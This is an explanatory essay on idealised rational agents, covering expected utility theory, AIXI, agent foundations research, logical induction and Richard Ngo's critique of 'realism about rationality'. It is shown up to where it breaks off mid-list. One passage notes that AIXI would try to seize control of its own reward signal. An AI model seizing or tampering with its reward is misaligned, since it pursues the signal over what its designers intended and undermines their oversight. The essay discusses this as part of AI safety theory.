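# What kind of inquiry is the study of idealised rational agents?

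## What is an idealised rational agent, and what is disputed about studying one?

An idealised rational agent is a model of a decision-maker without some of the limits that every real one has, such as finite computing power or inconsistent beliefs. Economists and philosophers have used such models for most of a century to study choice under uncertainty. More recently, a small group of researchers worried about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) began using them to try to learn what rational agency is and how real agents, especially AI systems, will behave. People who follow this work disagree about what kind of inquiry it is. Its papers consist largely of theorems, as in mathematics, but the researchers want the theorems to apply to the real world and eventually help people build safe machines. Parts of the work look more like philosophy, an attempt to work out what words such as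 "rational" and "agent" mean.

### The standard ideal

The usual version starts with beliefs. The agent holds each belief to some degree, and the degrees obey the laws of probability: each is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of two events that cannot both happen add up. When the agent learns something, it revises these numbers by Bayesian updating. Its new probability for a hypothesis, after some piece of evidence, is its old probability for the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by its old probability for the evidence. The agent also has preferences, which a utility function represents by attaching a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

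EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose someone offers the agent either a sure 40 or a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and that the agent's utility equals the money it receives. The sure option has an expected utility of 40 and the toss has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent chooses the toss.

Updating can reverse that choice. Suppose the agent does not know the coin's bias, and thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads three times in four or one time in four. The overall chance of heads is still a half, so the gamble is still worth 50. Then the agent sees one practice toss land tails. By the rule above, the probability that the coin is tails-heavy rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the chance of heads on the next toss drops to 3/8. The gamble is now worth 37.5, so the agent takes the 40.

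Much depends on the assumption that utility equals money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man, but not a poor one, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, because each further ducat means less to someone who already has many. If the agent's utility were the square root of money, the sure 40 would have a utility of about 6.3 and the fair toss an expected utility of only 5, so an equally ideal agent would refuse to gamble. Utilities also have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, because the order in which an agent ranks outcomes isn't enough to determine its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If the utilities are 5 for dry but encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free, taking the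 umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

They need not contain any information about what is worth wanting. An agent that preferred getting nothing to getting 100 could satisfy every condition above. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls such theories "a minimal account of rationality". They concern how an agent's attitudes fit together and leave aside which desires are appropriate.

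### Three readings of one sentence

"A rational agent takes the gamble" can be a norm, meaning that anyone who values money in this way and thinks the coin fair ought to gamble. Finding that many people refuse would not refute it, since they may all be making a mistake. A good argument that a reasonable person may refuse would count against it. The philosopher Lara Buchak has offered one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes among the rivals to expected utility. On her account, an agent may value every unit of money equally, yet give less than proportional weight to gains that arrive only in the luckier cases. If that weight is the square of the probability, the toss is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, and she keeps the 40. Critics answer that such agents contradict themselves over a series of decisions, or will turn down free information.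 Philosophers still disagree about whether these problems are real and whether they make the attitude irrational, so even the textbook norm is open to challenge.

If the sentence is read as a description, it means that real people with these beliefs and values do gamble. Observation can refute that claim, but one refusal to gamble proves very little, because an observer can always explain it with a curved utility function. Looking at several choices together avoids this problem. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known set of such choices in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million dollars to an 11% chance of 1 million. Most also prefer 1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires that 0.10 × U(5 million) be greater than 0.11 ×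 U(1 million), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function, curved or straight, fits both.

The curvature of the utility function also has trouble explaining ordinary caution about small bets. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Expected utility is false as an exact description of how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) collected many choices that violate it, some of which show a "certainty effect": people give extra weight to outcomes they regard as certain. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports that when researchers gave the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, they got the same results for 94% of the items,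 though some effects were weaker.

The third reading treats the idealised agent as a specification, from which a programmer builds a machine that works out both sums and picks the larger. It would count against the specification if the machine did not run, ran too slowly, or did something its makers never wanted because the utilities they supplied did not capture what they cared about. The program for one coin toss is a few lines long, but for a machine that acts in the wider world, somebody has to specify where the probabilities come from.

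People can easily switch from one reading to another without noticing. The Allais choices show that the description is false, but they don't count against the norm unless someone argues that the choosers are reasonable. A sound norm may also be useless as a specification.

### The same quarrel in social science

Social scientists have argued over the first two readings for decades. Rational choice theory is a family of models that assume people choose the best means to their ends, given their beliefs. Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, classifies views about what kind of assumption this is. Realists regard it as an empirical claim about the hidden causes of behaviour that can be tested and is roughly true. Instrumentalists regard it as an "as if" device, which modellers use because it yields accurate predictions, whether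 or not it describes how people actually think. Milton Friedman sometimes wrote like an instrumentalist. Karl Popper held the odder view that the assumption is empirical and false, but that social scientists should keep it anyway.

Everyone in this debate is an instrumentalist about the mathematics. They agree that it only represents a pattern of preference, and that shoppers do not multiply probabilities by utilities. They disagree about the plain-language claim that people choose what seems to them the best means.

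Tiefensee thinks both camps are wrong. Like the economist John Harsanyi before her, she holds that the assumption is a norm. Her first argument is that calling someone irrational criticises them, which a purely empirical description would not do. Her second comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. When a man drinks a glass of water, an observer credits him with a desire for water and a belief that the glass contains some, because together they make sense of the drinking. An interpreter who did not assume a fair degree of rationality could not ascribe beliefs or desires to anyone, and something whose conduct never made sense in these terms would not be an agent. Tiefensee concludes that no experiment could show that agents in general are irrational, though she allows for local lapses such as weakness of will or wishful thinking.

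The argument seems stronger for a minimal kind of rationality than for expected utility maximisation. Anyone can see what people who make the Allais choices want and believe, yet no utility function makes those choices maximise expected utility. So even if Davidson was right that every agent is rational to some minimal degree, how close a given agent, human or artificial, comes to the mathematical ideal is still an empirical question.

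### AIXI, and what it leaves out

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a very general answer to the question of where a machine's probabilities come from. It is an ideal method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, keeps those consistent with the data so far, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The probability of a sequence of data is roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence, so each extra bit halves the probability. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents the method as a universal solution to "passive" prediction problems, in which the predictor only observes. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, which means that no program can carry it out exactly.

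AIXI is an agent that combines Solomonoff induction with maximising expected reward. Hutter (2000) worked out the combination in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts it forward as a possible mathematical definition of AI. AIXI assumes only that the agent's surroundings follow some computable probability distribution. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) concedes that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but claims that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and that mathematicians can formalise it completely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible on the measure that Hutter and Shane Legg proposed, which scores an agent by how well it performs across a wide range of environments.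 This result supports AIXI less than it seems to, since the measure and the agent come from the same theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from a largely Google DeepMind team that includes Hutter and Legg, still treats "Universal AI" as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Real agents have limited time, memory and computing power, and reasoning well within those limits is called bounded rationality. An agent with one second to choose between the 40 and the toss may do better with a rough rule than with a calculation it cannot finish. Hutter's 2000 paper included a bounded version of his agent, which he argued is superior to any other agent with the same limits on time t and space l. But its computing time grows as t × 2^l, so with a space limit of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, t is multiplied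 by around 10^30. A rougher approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the impossible steps with efficient ones, and it learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought this finally muted the complaint that the work was only theory. It shows that the definition can guide a working program, at least on small games, but not whether the definition helps us understand powerful machines built by other methods.

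### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is research that seeks a general, mostly mathematical account of agents, motivated largely by AI safety. In the debates of 2017 to 2022, much of it was called highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), meaning the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on decision theory, logical uncertainty and related problems. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) say the common theme of this work is the places where traditional models of agents fail. For instance, the standard ideal agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it is never unsure whether an unproved theorem is true. It also interacts with the world through well-defined input and output channels, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

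Decision theory is on the list because philosophers disagree about what "given the act" means in the formula for expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right nine times in ten fills a closed box before the chooser decides what to take. She puts in $1 million if she expects the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the chooser to also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists treat the act as evidence of what is in the closed box, so they take only that box. Causal decision theorists take both because the choice can no longer affect the contents. HRAD researchers have worked almost entirely on functional decision theory, a newer proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

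Besides those two, the MIRI researchers most closely associated with HRAD include Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who wrote the fullest recent account of it, *Embedded Agency*. John Wentworth has pursued related aims. So has Richard Ngo, who in 2018 had written an essay sceptical of what he called "realism about rationality", roughly the view that reasoning has a simple and exact theory.

### Mathematics, science, engineering

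In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) uses deliberately simple models of mathematics and natural science to explain the field's awkward position. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms and rules of inference, and the axioms need not match anything real. A natural scientist starts from an observed phenomenon and looks for a theory, preferably a simple one, that explains it and correctly predicts something nobody has yet observed. In a similarly simple model of engineering, somebody wants a device that does a certain job, and the design is good if the device works.

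Altair, who studies idealised rational agents, thinks the field fits neither of his two models. The phenomenon is real, but the methods are almost exclusively mathematical, and researchers are not yet sure which mathematical objects to use. He finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help him at this stage. One reader replied that researchers can experiment on humans and existing AI models, and that a theory with no bearing on either deserves little trust when applied to more powerful machines.

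The disagreement about method stems from a disagreement about what is being studied. If the object is a definition such as AIXI, proof is enough, because the agent has whatever properties follow from the definition. If the object is agents in general, including people and language models, a proof about the definition must come with some reason to think that real agents resemble it. If the object is the concept of rational choice, the evidence will be mostly puzzle cases such as Newcomb's problem and careful people's conclusions about them.

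The test of success depends on the kind of inquiry. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It is computable but far too slow to use. It succeeded as mathematics because its proofs are correct. A natural scientist would ask whether any actual reasoner behaves like it, and a philosopher would ask whether people now think more clearly about uncertainty in mathematics. Engineers could set either of two tests, which Rice and Manheim distinguish. The weaker test requires the theory to let someone build at least one advanced AI system whose workings its makers understand. The stronger test requires it to let them predict, at least roughly, how any AI system will act, including systems that other people built by methods nobody understands.

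## Why study an ideal agent when every real agent is limited?

Physics students who work out how fast a block slides down a slope usually begin by ignoring friction. On a slope of 30 degrees, the block then accelerates at g sin θ, which is 4.9 metres per second squared. The student can account for friction by adding one term, which makes the acceleration g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. If μ is 0.1, the acceleration drops to about 4.05. The frictionless answer is about a fifth too high, but it gets more accurate as the surfaces get smoother, and the student can correct it without starting again.

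A carpenter's idea of a level shelf is a different sort of ideal. If the shelf slopes, she corrects the shelf, not her idea of level. She would be right to do so even if no shelf had ever been perfectly level.

People have used the perfectly rational agent both as an approximation of real agents and as a standard for judging them. An economist who predicts prices by assuming rational buyers treats their mistakes and poor memories as small enough to ignore or to add back later. Most philosophers use the agent as a standard, so when someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, they fault the beliefs rather than the theory. Researchers in agent foundations want to combine the two approaches. They hope to find out what good reasoning is, and then to add the limits back until the theory applies to a real machine.

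Adding limits back to a model of an ideal agent is harder than adding friction back to a physics problem. A physics problem without friction is a simpler version of the same problem, but a theory of reasoning that ignores limits on thought leaves out part of what it ought to explain. A chess player with an hour on her clock, for example, must decide which moves to think about and when to stop, which a player with unlimited time doesn't have to do.

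One contributor to the field prefers to compare it to non-Euclidean geometry. On this view, researchers describe a strange world, where agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist, and find it has a surprising amount in common with ours. Another researcher objected that only some of the work makes such assumptions, and that a major goal is to do without them.

### Unlimited chess

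Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for starting with the unlimited agent. He uses the term *unbounded analysis* for working out how a program would behave if it had more computing power than physics allows. His main example is the perfect chess program that Claude Shannon described in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. The program lists every possible game, move by move, to its end. The list is finite because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move end the game in a draw. The program labels each final position a win, a draw or a loss and then works backwards. A position is a win for the player whose turn it is if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Once the labels reach the opening position, they show which first moves are best.

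No computer could run this program, because there are about 10^120 possible games by Shannon's estimate. Shannon then described a more modest program, which would look a few moves ahead and estimate who was winning by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, and programmers needed several new ideas to get there. One was alpha-beta pruning, in which the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already looked at.

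Yudkowsky thinks Shannon had nevertheless understood something important, and he compares him with Edgar Allan Poe. In 1836 Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued, correctly, that it had a man inside, but also that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that wheels and gears couldn't do it because, unlike the steps in arithmetic, no chess move follows necessarily from the one before, and the opponent may do anything. Yudkowsky calls this argument amazingly sophisticated for its time and entirely wrong. Poe had noticed that the possibilities branch, which is what makes chess hard to compute, but it hadn't occurred to him that a machine could search the branches. According to Yudkowsky, someone who can't say how to solve a problem with infinite computing power is confused about what the work consists of, and certainly can't solve it with less.

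Chess supports his view in another way. Alpha-beta pruning always gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth, whereas stopping early and counting pieces may not. A programmer who wants to prove that a shortcut never changes the answer needs the exhaustive method to compare it with, even if no machine will ever run that method to the end of the game.

But chess is an easy example. Its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so Shannon could easily define perfect play. For an agent acting in the world, defining the equivalent of perfect play is most of the problem. Yudkowsky also concedes that Shannon's most obvious advantage over Poe was the work that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others had done on computation in the meantime. That counts in favour of general theory, and perhaps of idealisation too, since a Turing machine has an endless tape, unlike any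 real computer.

Language models are a harder case for him. Nobody wrote a program that could converse well given unlimited computing power, yet these models converse. A defender could reply that the training procedure, run on a big enough computer, is such a program. But then people can have such a program and still not understand what they have built. The argument seems right about what it takes to understand a system, but it overstates what it takes to build one.

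Yudkowsky also favours the method because a complete definition stops people from evading criticism by claiming they meant something else. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could make that reply. He also thought that the AI algorithms of the time (about a decade ago, according to a note beneath the article) were poorly suited to demonstrating problems that might appear in much more advanced systems, and that researchers could often pose those problems more easily on paper.

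### How it goes wrong

Since nobody can run an unlimited program, mistakes that a test would expose can survive for years. Yudkowsky describes two in particular.

Simplifying a problem can remove the part that was confusing. Yudkowsky's tiling agents problem asks how an agent could build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computing power, the first agent could simulate the successor exactly and check what it does. But an agent must be larger than any agent it contains an exact simulation of, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. This model excludes the case that matters, in which the successor is at least as capable as the agent that built it. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add what was lost as a requirement, which here means that the agent must be able to approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing everything the successor will do. He then considers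 agents that search for logical proofs about their successors, with no limit on the length of the search. Nobody knew how to make even those agents work, and he takes this as a sign that the simplified problem still contains something worth solving.

Or the researcher may hide the confusing part in a symbol. AIXI affects the world only through its outputs, whereas a real machine could drop an anvil on itself. Someone might try to account for this by adding to AIXI's formula a term for the expected utility of everything that alters or destroys the agent's own hardware. The formula would look complete, but nobody could calculate the new term.

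A critic in an online discussion of agent foundations worried that someone who has stumbled on a mathematical model can very easily fall into confirmation bias and stop asking whether the whole approach makes sense from first principles. The critic did accept that people can doodle in mathematics before they have a settled framework, as physicists and economists often do.

Yudkowsky's safeguards only partly address this. He says that a researcher should be suspicious when a paper is too easy to write, or when reading it leaves the problem as opaque as before. Both signs depend on the researcher's sense of difficulty and clarity, and an enthusiast for the model is badly placed to judge either. The demand for a complete definition works better because other people can apply it, as they did with AIXI's reward signal. But it protects only against vagueness, and a precise model may still have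 nothing to do with real agents.

### The cannonball

Yudkowsky made the case to a wider audience in his 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, set in an imaginary world that has flying machines but no Newtonian mechanics. A researcher there wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Her visitor doesn't see the point, because people want to reach the Moon and nobody plans to go there by cannonball.

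The reader knows why she is right. A cannonball stays in orbit if it falls towards the Earth as fast as the ground curves away beneath it, which requires v²/R = g, where v is its speed and R is the radius of the Earth. That gives a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second. In one second the ball falls 4.9 metres, and over 7.9 kilometres the Earth's surface drops 4.9 metres below a straight line. People who could not work this out would not be ready to aim a rocket at the Moon, however powerful its engines.

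*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier MIRI essay, makes the same comparison. It treats getting a rocket safely up to escape velocity, choosing a landing site, and "rocket alignment" as separate tasks. Rocket alignment is the technical work needed to reach the chosen destination, since carefully pointing the nose at the Moon isn't enough. MIRI's researchers likewise thought that making a machine powerful and deciding what it should do would not settle how to get it to do that. Yudkowsky says that the tiling agents problem plays the role of the cannonball in their research.

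The analogy explains very well why somebody might work on a problem that looks useless, but it is a weaker argument that this particular work will prove useful. One reader complained that it was unfairly set up to favour MIRI, and the complaint has some merit. The visitor looks foolish because we know that Newton's laws exist. The cannonball is a useful idealisation because the same laws govern a real rocket, so an engineer can add the air, the Moon's gravity and the changing weight of the fuel, and keep everything learned from the simple case. If there are laws of that kind for agents, the tiling problem may well be a good place to look for them, but the dialogue gives no independent reason to believe that there are.

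### Is it better to be nearer the ideal?

An ideal could be useful as a standard even if nobody can develop it into a description of real agents. But then a limited agent should do better by coming closer to the ideal, and whether it does depends on how it gets closer.

Take someone whose credence, or degree of belief, is 0.8 in some claim A and 0.4 in not-A. The laws of probability require the two to add up to 1, so her credences are incoherent. One common way to score accuracy is to take the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), square it and add up the results. If A is true, her error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. If A is false, it is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00. Here is what happens if she changes her mind in various ways:

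| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 makes her more accurate whether or not A is true. If each pair of credences is a point on a graph, the coherent pairs form a straight line that includes (1, 0), where A is true, and (0, 1), where A is false. The point on that line nearest to where she started is (0.7, 0.3). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces her squared distance to every point on the line by the same amount, 0.02. Moving only halfway, to 0.75 and 0.35, also makes her more accurate in both cases.

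But she might easily have kept her credence in not-A at 0.4 and lowered her credence in A from 0.8 to 0.6. That pair is coherent, but if A is true it makes her less accurate than she was before. The only coherent pairs that are sure to improve her accuracy, whether or not A is true, put her credence in A between about 0.684 and 0.707. Becoming less incoherent doesn't guarantee an improvement either. If she moves to 0.7 and 0.4, she halves the excess over 1 but is still less accurate than before if A is true.

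Philosophers also measure incoherence by how much money a bookmaker could make from it. With her original credences, she would pay 80 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A is true and 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A is false. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1, a loss of 20 cents. With credences of 0.7 and 0.4 she would lose only 10 cents, so by this measure she has improved, although her beliefs may have become less accurate.

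Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), her book on degrees of rationality, that imperfect thinkers do benefit from approximating the ideal, provided they reduce their incoherence in the right way. The example supports both her claim and its condition, but it is very simple. Someone with thousands of interrelated beliefs may have no practical way to find the nearest coherent set.

Economists know a general form of this problem as the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that if an economy can't satisfy one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, satisfying more of the others may make things worse. The textbook example is a monopolist who pollutes. Monopolies produce too little, so breaking one up normally helps, but breaking up this one would also increase pollution.

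An individual agent's faults can offset each other in the same way. Suppose a gambler can either take 40 for certain or toss a coin that pays 100 on heads, and her evidence puts the chance of heads at 0.3. The toss is worth 30 on average, so she ought to take the 40. But she hasn't thought the evidence through and believes the coin is fair. She is also cautious in the way Lara Buchak describes, and weights the gain by the square of its probability. She therefore values the toss at 25 and takes the 40, as an ideal agent with her evidence would. The standard theory counts her caution as a mistake, but if someone talked her out of it, she would value the toss at 50, choose it, and end up 10 worse off on average.

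Thinking harder can lead a limited agent to worse choices. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau found artificial games in which a program that looks further ahead chooses worse moves, because errors in its estimates of distant positions build up as it works backwards. Chess programs generally do play better when they search more deeply, but programmers had to find that out by trying it, because it doesn't follow from the fact that a complete search would be perfect.

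The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of rationality in abstraction from human limits in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), and distinguishes it from the study of norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. If these are separate inquiries, the gambler's story is no objection to expected utility as a standard. But that standard alone is poor advice for someone who can only meet part of it, so limited reasoners also need a standard they can satisfy.

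### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is the main attempt to provide one in agent foundations. It starts from a limit that probability theory ignores. People can be unsure how a coin landed because they haven't looked, but they can also be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 because they haven't done the calculation. The laws of probability have no room for this second kind of uncertainty, which can be resolved by thinking alone. They require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

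The bookmaker's test has the same flaw. A bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone who is ignorant of a single logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. The researchers proposed limiting the bookmakers too.

We can picture the reasoner as running a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and each day the reasoner sets prices at which anyone may buy or sell. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner thinks the sentence is 75% likely to be true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover publishes a growing list of results. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

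The traders are computer programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader may run for longer each day, but its running time can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the number of days, such as n² or n³. A trader "exploits" the market if it makes unlimited profits at limited risk. To test for this, the researchers value its holdings each day under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the theorems published so far. Over all days and all those assignments, the value must never drop below some fixed floor but must have no ceiling.

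Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem-prover takes 100 days to publish the result, the trader will have risked about $50 by then. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so the profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover has established that at least one of two sentences is true. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10, even if neither sentence has a proof.

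A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices. The definition doesn't include the laws of probability, but the prices satisfy them in the limit. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between two levels forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. If a theorem's price settled below $1, a trader could buy a share each day after the theorem was published and profit every time. And if a reasoner kept its price for A at 80 cents and its price for not-A at 40, a trader could sell one of each every day, take $1.20 and owe only $1. So a logical inductor can have the incoherent credences in the table above for a time, but not forever.

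Coherence in the limit is not much of an achievement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 0, change it to 1 whenever a proof appeared, and end up certain of all the theorems and nothing else. They wanted good judgement before the proof arrives. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Anyone can quickly write down the claim that the program's output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, but checking it means running the program, which might take until long after day n. If the price of the nth claim on day n kept falling short of $1, a trader could buy those claims cheaply and wait for the proofs. So from some point on, a logical inductor must price each new claim near $1 long before anyone can check it. The researchers compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could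 have verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the rest. When no trader can predict a pattern, the prices settle at the observed frequency, so the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7 is priced at about 10 cents.

To show that logical inductors exist, the researchers had to set prices based on traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Take the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." It is true if the price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy, and false otherwise, so everyone should sell. If traders can switch abruptly between buying and selling, no price works. The researchers therefore require each order to vary continuously with the prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, then guarantees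 that suitable prices exist for all the sentences together.

The algorithm combines all the traders into one. It lists them, admits the kth on day k, stops each from exceeding a budget, and gives smaller weights to those further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Its total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

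Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. This is the best evidence that resistance to exploitation captures something about good reasoning. One of the five missing properties is unattainable, because no computable method that becomes coherent in the limit can also be guaranteed to approach certainty about every true generalisation as it sees more examples. Two others matter more to anyone with a limited computer. The algorithm is far too inefficient to be practical, and it has no way of deciding what to think about next, which was the chess player's problem.

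The guarantees also concern only the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner meets the criterion, so it could publish nonsense for the first million days and still qualify. No program can calculate how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1 and stay there, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. The researchers say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare them with Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run, but whose basic scheme of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning.

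### Dragging the ideal down to Earth

In 2020, Abram Demski and Richard Ngo disputed whether logical induction is the study of a limited reasoner or a perfect one. Ngo, who by then was asking whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, had grouped logical induction with AIXI as an analysis of that limit. Demski strongly disagreed. He thought logical induction's significant contribution was to make rationality more bounded. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) had described it in similar terms, presenting the logical induction criterion as a source of desirable properties for "bounded reasoners".

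Demski said that agent foundations as a whole had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to break it down. He explained that its models still need enormous computing power because the researchers start with the ideal and "try to drag it down to Earth", while others might work upwards from real agents. He added that this description felt a bit fake but was somewhat useful.

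Ngo liked the point about boundedness but doubted the strategy. He replied that if the starting point is incoherent, adding bounds to it won't get very far. For example, if AIXI isn't useful to study, then AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of it, probably isn't either. He cautioned that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl and admitted that he had not yet made the argument thoroughly.

Demski defended starting from an ideal by pointing to the approach's record. Probability theory began with gambling and is now a precise tool for statisticians and a looser guide for everyone else. But he more or less gave up defending AIXItl, which he compared to stuffing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". AIXItl keeps the original definition of success and only limits the computing resources. Logical induction redefines success so that a reasoner can achieve it without knowing everything, and the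 researchers had to solve new problems to find that definition.

The self-referential sentence is a good test of Ngo's objection. A reasoner that had to judge its own prices with perfect precision, while traders responded to them with perfect precision, would face a contradictory demand. A small loss of precision was enough to remove the contradiction, so researchers can sometimes fix an incoherent ideal by relaxing it. But they could do so here because they could state exactly where the contradiction lay. Ngo suspected that nobody can say what perfect rationality would be for an agent acting in the world. If that is the trouble, researchers have no specific contradiction to fix. Logical induction doesn't settle the matter, because it deals only with beliefs, and a theory of agents would also have to include actions and goals.

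## What does realism about rationality claim?

Richard Ngo named the view in September 2018, in an essay explaining why he was sceptical of agent foundations. He felt that his doubts about the research were closely tied to doubts about a way of thinking common among rationalists, a loose community of people who want to reason better, many of them readers of Yudkowsky. He called that way of thinking "realism about rationality", by analogy with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He wrote the essay mainly to explain his position, not to justify it, and readers soon disagreed about what the position was.

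### Momentum and fitness

Ngo starts with three properties people use to describe and predict things: momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-tonne railway truck rolling at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1-tonne truck and couples to it, the pair rolls on at 2 metres per second, because the total momentum stays the same. This result doesn't depend on what the trucks contain or who built them.

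An organism's fitness is roughly how well equipped it is to leave descendants. Ngo accepts that nothing in biology makes sense without the idea, but no biologist can look at an animal and write a simple equation for its fitness in terms of more basic traits. A thick coat helps a fox in the snow and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps depends on what the fox eats and what hunts it. A full formula would have to describe the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings, so Ngo doesn't think biologists have merely failed to find a simple one so far.

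A realist about rationality thinks that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. Ngo leaned the other way, mostly because every example of intelligence we have is messy, including humans, animals and neural networks. He admitted that people cope well with many problems their ancestors never faced, which suggests some general principle is at work. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't make fitness easier to formalise. He was generally optimistic about using mathematics to describe things, but less so about using it to describe intelligent thought.

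The comparison is easy to misread because fitness has a simple definition. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it just means the expected number of descendants. Ngo replied that one can define intelligence in the same way, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. The measure Hutter and Legg proposed is of this type. But he doubted that there was a simple account of how a mind manages to perform well.

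### The nine ideas

Ngo lists nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset. He doesn't claim that all of them are false.

Three are about what an intelligent system is like:

- A simple yet powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. Ngo doesn't count AIXI, which he regards as brute force. Physics isn't a simple theory of biology either, even if every rabbit obeys it.
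- There is an "ideal" decision theory. If so, the dispute over Newcomb's problem has a right answer.
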